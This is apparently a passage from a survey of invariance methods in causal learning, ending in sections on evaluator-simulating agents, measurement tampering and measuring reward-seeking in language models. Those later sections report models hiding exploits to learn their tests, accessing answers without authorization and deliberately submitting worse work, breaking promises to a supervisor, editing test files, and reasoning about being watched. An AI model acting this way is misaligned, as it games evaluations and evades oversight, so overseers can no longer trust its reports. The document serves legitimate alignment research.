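A nonlinear form of invariant causal prediction selected no variables. The experiment's design made this result unavoidable, though Gu and colleagues attribute it to the method's caution. The disturbances affected none of the causes of Y, so Y should have had the same distribution in both environments. The empty set is then invariant, which makes the intersection of the invariant sets empty however much data there is. The neural version succeeded because it searches for the largest invariant set, and the experimenters had disturbed the misleading variable that it might otherwise have included.

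### The cost of searching

Each additional predictor doubles the number of subsets. The 13 predictors in the school data gave 8,192, and 40 would give about a trillion. Checking one subset in a linear model is easy, so a clever algorithm might conceivably find an invariant set without checking every one.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no efficient algorithm can determine in every case whether an invariant set of predictors exists, unless P = NP. They consider a linear model and two environments, where a set is invariant if its predictors have the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists expect. The proof translates a standard hard problem,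 choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true, into a pair of environments. Each solution of the formula corresponds to one invariant set.

The question is hard to answer even when the exact variances and covariances are known, so more data would not remove the difficulty. It is still hard when the environments differ enough to identify the answer, and when every wrong set gives very different predictions in the two environments. Finding the best linear predictor, by contrast, takes only routine arithmetic.

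The theorem concerns the worst case, and real problems may have structure that makes them easier. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) presents a method that avoids the exponential search. Zhang and colleagues note that the method relies on a linear model of the entire system and on disturbances that add to the variables in a particular way.

Gu and colleagues relax the requirement of exact invariance. Their estimator penalizes each predictor according to how much the predictions can vary between environments when that predictor is included. One setting limits the computation used to calculate these penalties, and another sets their weight. The estimator is ordinary regression on the pooled data when the weight is zero, and it recovers the causal coefficients when the weight is large, provided the variables have a suitably simple structure or the computation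 covers all subsets of predictors.

Intermediate settings are useful because strict invariance can sacrifice accuracy. Suppose that a program has to tell cows from camels, and that 95% of the animals in one collection of photographs, but only 70% in another, stand on their usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels. An invariant classifier ignores the background. This protects it in a place where the backgrounds are reversed, but it may do worse than a less strict classifier wherever more than half of the animals stand on their usual ground. (Invariant risk minimization, which section 8 covers, applies the same principle to features that a network learns for itself.)

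Zhang and colleagues keep exact invariance and make the search more efficient. They score each set of variables by how much its coefficients and prediction error vary between environments. For each variable, they then find the lowest score among the sets that leave it out. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set includes the variable, so it must be a cause. In the worked example, the sets without X₁ are the empty set and {X₂}, and both fail, so X₁ is a cause. The set {X₁} leaves out X₂ and passes, so there is no evidence that X₂ is a cause.

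Their algorithm discards whole groups of subsets once it can show that none of them could beat the best set found so far. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, but it gives a bound on how far its current answer could be from the best one, which earlier shortcuts didn't provide. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on simulated data and on a physical device, the test found more true causes than invariant causal prediction while keeping false claims at the intended rate.

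## Do invariance methods work in practice, and what do they reveal about agents?

The methods in section 7 start from a list of variables that might be causes. A photograph provides only pixels, and no single pixel determines whether the animal in it is a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed that a network should learn its own features, chosen so that the same prediction rule based on them is best in every training environment.

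### Learning features instead of selecting variables

Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the rule that turns those features into a prediction of Y, and R_e the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimization looks for the Φ and w that

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible rule for Φ in each environment separately.

With the usual measures of error, the condition means that inputs with the same features have the same average Y in every environment. Unlike invariant causal prediction, it allows the amount of noise in Y to vary between environments.

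Enforcing the condition exactly is hard, because each environment adds its own optimization problem. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and treats w as a number that multiplies it:

minimize Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the method penalizes the network. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary training, which minimizes error on all the data.

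Arjovsky and colleagues tried IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard set of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random in a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

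| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, which predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments. The model trained with IRMv1 relied mostly on shape, because shape was equally reliable in both environments and colour was not. But Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by checking accuracy in the test environment, which is impossible when preparing for an environment that nobody has seen yet. They did not tune ordinary training in this way.

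### Errors that the penalty misses

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which points to a label of 1 or −1. When shape and colour match the label as often as in the original dataset, a large invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty produces a predictor that ignores colour. They then let shape match the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Although shape now predicts the label better than colour does, a large IRM penalty makes the predictor rely on colour more than ordinary training does.

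The table gives its predictions when shape points to 1, along with the average labels that follow from these percentages.

| | Colour also points to 1 | Colour points to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Average label, first training environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Average label, second training environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Average label if colour matches only 10% of the time | 0 | 0.98 |

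The average labels change between environments, so this predictor isn't invariant. It incurs no penalty because its predictions are too high in one column and too low in the other, and multiplying them all by the same number would not reduce the error. The errors balance no matter how reliable colour is, so adding more environments of this kind would not raise the penalty. They would help only if they made colour so unreliable on average that the predictor's ordinary error ruled it out.

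When colour matches the label only 10% of the time, this predictor has an error of 0.38 (half the average squared difference), compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor that ignores colour. The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits, where IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training.

### How many environments it takes

Even the exact condition can fail if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have one that varies between environments. If the inputs are linear mixtures of these features, the method generally recovers the right predictor when there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, the solution with the lowest error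 uses some of the varying features.

Suppose two misleading cues point to the correct label with strengths 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments. If the cues are equally noisy, a rule based on the sum works equally well in both and appears invariant. A third environment, in which both cues had a strength of 1, would show that it isn't. Photographs can contain a great many varying features, and few datasets come from that many environments.

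For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can ignore the varying features on almost all the training data but use them, as an ordinarily trained predictor would, in any environment that differs enough from those in training. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows. If the relationships between those features and the label reverse, the predictor is almost always wrong.

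The theorem doesn't show that training would find this predictor. Kamath and colleagues note that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, so the network can in effect memorize which environment it is in. They also prove that, when inputs have finitely many possible values and the environments vary smoothly enough, almost any two environments are enough for the exact condition to identify what is invariant across all of them. Their guarantee for the practical version needs infinitely many environments.

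### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 networks. They trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and averaged over the choices of test environment. They also compared three ways of choosing settings such as λ. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training first, then for invariant risk minimization.

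| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST | Average of all seven collections |
|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 52.0%, 51.8% | 67.0%, 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2%, 36.3% | 63.8%, 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5%, 70.2% | 68.9%, 69.2% |

The large advantage on Colored MNIST appeared only when the experimenters could use the test environment to choose settings. On images like those in training, colour improves accuracy, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours networks that use colour. Across the seven collections, none of the eight alternatives improved on ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

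These results are strong evidence against expecting a general benefit, but a weaker test of the idea itself. In the collections other than Colored MNIST, the environments change how images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not which label belongs to a given image, so the method may have had few unstable relationships to remove. However, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested the method on digits with misleading colours, and it still did no better than ordinary training.

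Some of the trouble lies in the optimization. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test errors on one version of Colored MNIST. Ordinary training scored 0.73 and IRMv1 scored 0.69, the same as a predictor that always gives both labels equal odds. Enforcing the same condition differently reduced the error to 0.47, and modifying the condition reduced it to 0.29.

Researchers have continued to develop such methods, but *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls ordinary training "hard to beat" and cites similar findings on WILDS, a later benchmark, and in federated learning, where the training data stay in separate places. *Moment Alignment* (2025) belongs to a newer family of methods that match the slope or curvature of the error across environments. It mentions a 2023 result that matching slopes doesn't guarantee a small error in a new environment. Invariant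 risk minimization now often serves as a baseline, as in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), though *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) also applies it to a practical problem in drilling.

### Imitators that follow the brake light

An agent trained by imitation learns to predict an expert's actions from the situations in which the expert took them. It can base its predictions on the wrong input, like a network that recognizes digits by their colour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light predicts braking well, since someone who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. A network whose input includes the dashboard may therefore learn to brake only when the light is on. Such a network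 doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out, because the light is still off. Removing the dashboard from the input forces the network to learn from the road.

More recordings of the expert would not expose the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in every recording. The mistake appears only when the network drives, because its own actions then determine whether the light is on.

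De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five simulated tasks by giving the imitator its previous action as an extra input, for example as a number in the corner of a video game's screen. In Pong, imitators with this input predicted unseen expert moves better but scored fewer points when they played. An earlier experiment by other researchers had a similar result in a realistic driving game. A network also given the car's past path predicted the expert better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for a network without it.

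To find the right inputs, de Haan and colleagues intervene:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert while hiding random subsets of its inputs. The network then contains a policy for every subset.
2. Run policies that use different subsets. Either record the total reward each one earns, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
3. Estimate how much each input helps, and keep the subset that does best.

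When de Haan and colleagues used rewards, a few tens of trial runs were enough in the two simplest tasks to perform nearly as well as imitators that had never seen the misleading input. They checked that the method had selected the true causes in those tasks. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert also helped in the two simplest tasks and took far fewer questions than a standard method, but it didn't work in the video games.

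The expert's answers show which inputs the expert uses, while rewards show which inputs a successful policy needs. If the expert had a bad habit, such as braking at every billboard, learning from the expert's answers would preserve it and learning from rewards would tend to remove it.

The method also needs each input to represent a separate fact. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs in one task so that each mixed several facts, performance dropped, especially when the method used expert answers. They also planted the misleading information themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the method would find a real brake light in a camera image.

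Later work takes other approaches. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treat the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the expert's braking and the light. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer imitators away from misleading inputs.

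### Invariance applied to actions and rewards

With data such as hospital records, an experimenter may be unable to question the expert or let an imitator practise. For such cases, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use recordings from several environments. They assume that the expert responds to the same underlying facts everywhere and that the environments differ only in other respects. Their network learns features that a second network cannot use to tell the environments apart, and bases its imitation on them. It learns separate features for whatever is specific to each environment.

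Bica and colleagues ran one test on intensive-care records, where the action to imitate was putting a patient on a ventilator. They added a misleading variable that matched the clinicians' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test environment. In training, an imitator could predict decisions well by predicting the opposite of the variable. The new method agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 79.4% for the best existing method. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to four existing methods slightly improved one and made the other three worse.

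The result shows that the method can ignore a variable built to satisfy its assumptions. Real hospitals may violate those assumptions. If one hospital has sicker patients, severity of illness helps identify the hospital, so the method may discard severity even though it is a real cause of the decision. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching the distribution of features across environments can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't show that patients would do better.

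In reinforcement learning, researchers can apply invariance to the reward instead. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) consider environments that look different but work in the same way, such as kitchens with different wallpaper for a robot that washes dishes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent can ignore everything except the variables that affect reward and the variables that influence those over time. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example, position and angle determine the reward at each moment, but the agent also needs to know how fast the cart and pole are moving, because this affects their later positions. Identifying the relevant variables still requires environments that differ in suitable ways.

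A reward learned from people's judgements can also depend on misleading features. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues found this in three robot tasks, even when the reward was learned from many comparisons between runs.

### Inputs, causes of reward and outcomes

None of Bica and colleagues' tasks contains rival goals like CoinRun's coin and wall. A hypothetical pair of CoinRun environments can illustrate what invariance could reveal about such goals. The coin is away from the wall in 2% of levels in one environment and 10% in the other. The agent runs to the wall and ignores the coin, although it still touches any coin at the wall.

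An analyst could first look for the causes of reward. Reaching the wall earns a reward in 98% of levels in one environment and 90% in the other, whereas touching the coin always earns one. An invariance test would correctly identify the coin as the cause. But this agent isn't pursuing the coin, so knowing what causes reward doesn't reveal its goal.

The analyst could instead look for the causes of the agent's moves. These might include the enemies and gaps ahead of it, but not the coin's position. That would be evidence against coin-seeking, because an agent seeking a coin it can see should respond to where the coin is. But if the moves did depend on the coin's position, the agent might be seeking the coin, avoiding it or using it as a landmark for the wall. This analysis can't include the outcome as a cause, because the outcome comes after the move. The agent may act because it expects an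 outcome, but that expectation isn't one of its inputs.

To find out which outcome an agent acts for, an experimenter needs a test like those in section 6, which change what the agent's actions lead to but should leave what it sees the same. Suppose a driver always brakes for people in the road. The driver might be trying to spare the people or to protect the car. The driver then learns that the figures on a test track are concrete statues. The view through the windscreen hasn't changed, but hitting a figure would damage only the car. A driver who cared only about people would have no reason to brake, while one protecting the car would still brake. If the figures were soft foam, neither driver would need to brake.

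An imitator trained on camera images may be unable to learn what the figures in them are made of. If it brakes for every figure, it could be pursuing a goal or following a fixed rule that links figures to braking.

This test requires the agent's policy to change when the consequences of its actions change, whereas invariance methods require the policy to stay the same across environments. An experimenter can therefore first hold the consequences of each action fixed and use invariance methods to learn which inputs the agent relies on. They can then keep those inputs the same and change one consequence at a time.

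## Can a test separate the intended result from the evaluator's approval?

The tests in section 6 change what an agent's actions lead to. For an AI system in training, nearly every action leads to a score from an evaluator. The system may come to pursue either the result its designers wanted or the evaluator's approval. The two are coextensive wherever the evaluator judges correctly.

When experimenters put coins in unusual places during training, the reward stayed with the coin, so the agent learned to collect the coin rather than go to the wall. Further training does not separate the intended result from the evaluator's approval in this way. The two differ only when the evaluator is wrong, and in those cases the reward follows approval, so training strengthens the unwanted target. Cases that the evaluator judges correctly reward both targets equally, however many there are. The intended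 result and approval resemble the room and the sensor in section 2, except that here the evaluator's judgment also determines the reward used in training.

### An agent that simulates its evaluator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners can see only through a camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing picture, the video looks the same, but the system may know that the diamond is gone. The owners want to train the system to answer questions honestly, but they can grade its answers only by what they see. Until someone fools the camera, a system that reports what it knows earns the same score as one that predicts what a person watching the video would say.

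*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, gives the problem a mathematical form. A variable is latent for the people asking the questions if they cannot observe it directly. An agent's answer about a variable Y is honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable:

P(Y = answer | observations) ≥ P(Y = y | observations) for every other value y,

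where P is the agent's own probability. An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on a linesman will honestly make a wrong call when the linesman makes a mistake. But if an agent is capable enough, and observes enough to work out the truth, its honest answers are also the true ones. Developers who cannot read an agent's beliefs could then reward true answers instead, provided they know which answers are true.

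The paper's running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from one station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the system learns of this. If the developers check its answers against another station, a capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other readings or from how windy the place usually is.

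In the paper, the jammed gauge illustrates what it means to stay capable when conditions change. It would also distinguish the goal of honesty from the goal of approval if the developers graded answers using the same gauge and did not know that it had jammed.

| Gauge | Weather | Honest answer | Answer that wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Windy | Windy | Windy |
| Working | Calm | Calm | Calm |
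| Jammed | Windy, as the other readings suggest | Windy | Calm |

An agent that always gives the answer in the last column is an evaluation simulator. (Christiano and colleagues called it a human simulator, but the evaluator could also be a program.)

The effect of the evaluator's mistakes during training depends on whether the agent can predict them. If the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, the true answer is still the most likely to win approval. But if the evaluator always trusts the gauge, and the agent can tell when the gauge has jammed, a false answer scores better on windy days. The paper proves that when mistakes are learnable in this way, every agent that performs as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

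The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof has four steps:

1. In training, the evaluator's verdict always matches the truth, so "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" make the same policies optimal. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity. It is the definition of coextensive reward functions from section 1, applied to the training situations.
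2. Consider an agent that gives the evaluator's answer as reliably as possible in every situation, including those outside training. It performs perfectly in training.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. There the agent gives the wrong answer, although it has what it needs to give the right one.
4. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce this agent.

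Perfect feedback during training therefore does not guarantee honest answers afterwards.

### What a solution would have to change

The theorem shows that such training may produce an evaluation simulator, but doesn't give the probability that it will. Its central assumption is indifference, meaning that the training strategy doesn't favour either of two agents that behave identically in training. A solution would have to drop this assumption and favour an honest agent over a simulator on some basis other than behaviour in training. That basis might be feedback on the agent's internal workings, which section 10 covers. Biases in how networks learn, or the midtraining documents in section 4, might also make honesty more likely, but this would fall short of the guarantee that the theorem rules out.

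Developers can also reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, making a latent variable observable. Better instruments can similarly let developers observe what they previously had to infer, but only if some instrument can reveal it. The theorem still applies if the evaluator remains fallible anywhere outside training.

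Economists have a partial solution to a similar problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works because the winner gets the object. An AI system should answer honestly even when nothing it values depends on the answer, so its developers have to shape its goals as well as the rewards it gets in one situation.

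The theorem also rests on an overly optimistic assumption about real systems, that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If an advanced system's model of the world contained nothing corresponding to "wind", it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer about wind.

### Tampered measurements

Experimenters can build a case that separates the intended result from the evaluator's approval if they know something the evaluator does not. Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues did so in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Measurement tampering is when a system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. For example, a program that passes every test might work properly, or it might recognize the tests and return the expected answers.

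Each of Roger and colleagues' four datasets pairs texts with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. A detector then has to decide whether the outcome really occurred in cases where every measurement indicates success. Roger and colleagues knew the answers, so they could score the detector on the cases that would fool an evaluator who relied on the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection. In 2024, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues presented "quirky" language models, which answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. Researchers can use these models to test whether a model's internal activations reveal the right answer.

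More recent models have tried to game their evaluations without being trained to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

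### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Such cases show that a model can put approval ahead of the intended result, but not how strongly approval influences a model in general. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model seeks approval, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour.

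Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is an unreliable way to change what a model believes about them, because the model may disbelieve the statement or take it as a sign that someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues instead train the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world where the grader has those preferences. Earlier research found that models treat claims learned this way much like real knowledge.

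Instilling a single belief is not enough. Suppose that a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and then starts using them. It might be seeking approval, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted them. Their final method therefore sets the grader against another party:

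1. Choose a feature with two mutually exclusive options, such as comprehensions and loops.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which users prefer loops. The documents describe what each party wants and never show a model responding to it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
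4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

As their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines it, the measure is

grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, other party wants f),

where "rate" is how often the model's output has feature f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, however much it likes comprehensions, because its own taste affects both rates equally.

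### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

One test of honesty gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by using a tool that edits files. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other version, these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

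| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two sets of documents mention honesty equally often as something that one of the two parties wants, so a general reminder about honesty can't explain the late checkpoint's gap. In one run, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader usually checks whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

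The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. So an honest answer from this checkpoint would be weak evidence that it valued honesty.

At four checkpoints, the researchers also tested three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws in every pairing. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. They converted each rate r to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the promise test's gaps would be about 0.75 and 4.2.

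Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. In the other pairings, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in the short Python tasks and the promise task, but results were mixed in two of the other sets that the researchers examined closely.

The gap could also grow while the preference for the grader stayed the same, if later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often. The flat results for other parties do not rule this out, because better recall would not create a preference where none existed. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

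### Checking the method on known targets

To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One version tried to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, when the grader was set against the user, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

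The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader over the user on the three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its new target least well. Its gaps had moved towards the user compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less strict, because a failure of the method would look much the same. The result is better support for using the gap to compare versions of one model than for treating a single gap as proof of which party a model serves.

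The researchers also tested two models they had not trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded both models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

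The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than one trick. Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and more explicitly than Kimi K2.5, which agrees with the measurements. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company may not treat as relevant to itself.

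### Side effects and limits of the method

The conclusions are about the original model, but training on the documents creates a new one. Some trained copies produced garbled text because they failed to stop, and the researchers discarded those outputs. In the early o3 checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more salient. Comparing two copies cancels only the side effects they share. The researchers did not compare the original and trained models broadly on unrelated tasks.

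Each reported rate also comes from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents could produce more variation.

A small gap is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. In complicated tasks, a model may also not recall a belief that it can state when asked. So if a new model showed no gap, it might not be seeking approval, or the documents might not have worked.

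The size of a gap also depends on how believable and appealing the documents make each party. These differences can bias a comparison between the grader and the leadership. They are unlikely to explain a change in the gap over time, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents. However, the evidence for such a change comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

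Even a large, reliable gap leaves several targets coextensive. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid changes to some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes further candidates. One model might want a high reward for the whole episode, while another might want each action to earn a high return, which is the total reward from that action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, every action's return equals the episode's reward, so the two models behave identically. Rewards at several points in the episode could separate them, because an action that improved its own return might reduce the total.

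### What happens when a model recognizes a test

A test of this pair usually gives the model a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unsupervised. If the model realizes that someone is watching, good behaviour also wins approval, so the test no longer distinguishes the two targets.

An invented example shows how much evidence this can cost. Suppose that one model always does what its developers intend and another seeks approval. The approval-seeker recognizes a test with probability q and then behaves well. Otherwise, it behaves well only 10% of the time. By the formula in section 3, a good result multiplies the observer's odds in favour of the first model by

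1 / (q + 0.1(1 − q)).

If the approval-seeker never recognizes tests, this factor is 10. If it recognizes half of them, the factor is about 1.8, and if it recognizes nine in ten, the factor is about 1.1. Repeating a test that the model has recognized adds nothing. Bad behaviour still counts against the model, but the observer sees it less often.

Højmark and colleagues found examples of this when they put the parties' preferences in the prompt. One model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward this. An observer who saw only the answer would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

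OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, traces how o3 developed "metagaming", which means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test, even where the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

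A model that recognizes a test may still behave badly, because it can misjudge what the test rewards. It may correctly infer that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the right answer is to follow every instruction. In several of the scenarios, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often as before.

Later training can make the results harder to interpret. In the report-falsification test, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, and its rate of written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

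The contrastive method avoids part of this problem because the prompt contains nothing about the grader's preferences that could make the model suspicious. The researchers scanned the outputs and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs. However, a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had changed and hide the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

### Why varied training may favour approval

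Varied training helped in section 4 because it included cases that separated a proxy from the intended goal. But approval, unlike those proxies, coincides with reward in every training environment. Varied training can therefore weaken narrow proxies while leaving approval-seeking unchanged or even strengthening it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how training can spread a trait that it never rewards directly. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z is

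change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where w measures how strongly selection favours each individual, or here each of a model's answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. If those answers earn 0.6 on average and the rest earn 0.5, and training multiplies answers in proportion to reward, the share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. If both kinds earn the same, it does not change. Approval-seeking therefore spreads when it helps the model score better, for instance by exploiting predictable mistakes in grading.

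In the paper's first experiment, a simple simulated policy earned reward only for the quality of its actions. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, although the reward function was the same in both cases. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when reward-seeking would win over ordinary skill. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

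ps + (1 − p)l,

where p is the probability that it reasons about the grader, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If s is larger than l, training raises p. But when p starts at one in a thousand, the model hardly ever tries reward-seeking, so this happens slowly. With only one environment, l may catch up with s first, and the advantage of reward-seeking disappears.

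More environments favour reward-seeking if the habit of asking what the grader wants carries over between them, while local skills have to be learned separately in each. Every environment then strengthens the same habit. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win out over local skills, and this relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as local skills. The model also treats reward-seeking as a single trait that is either present or absent in each attempt, and the post warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

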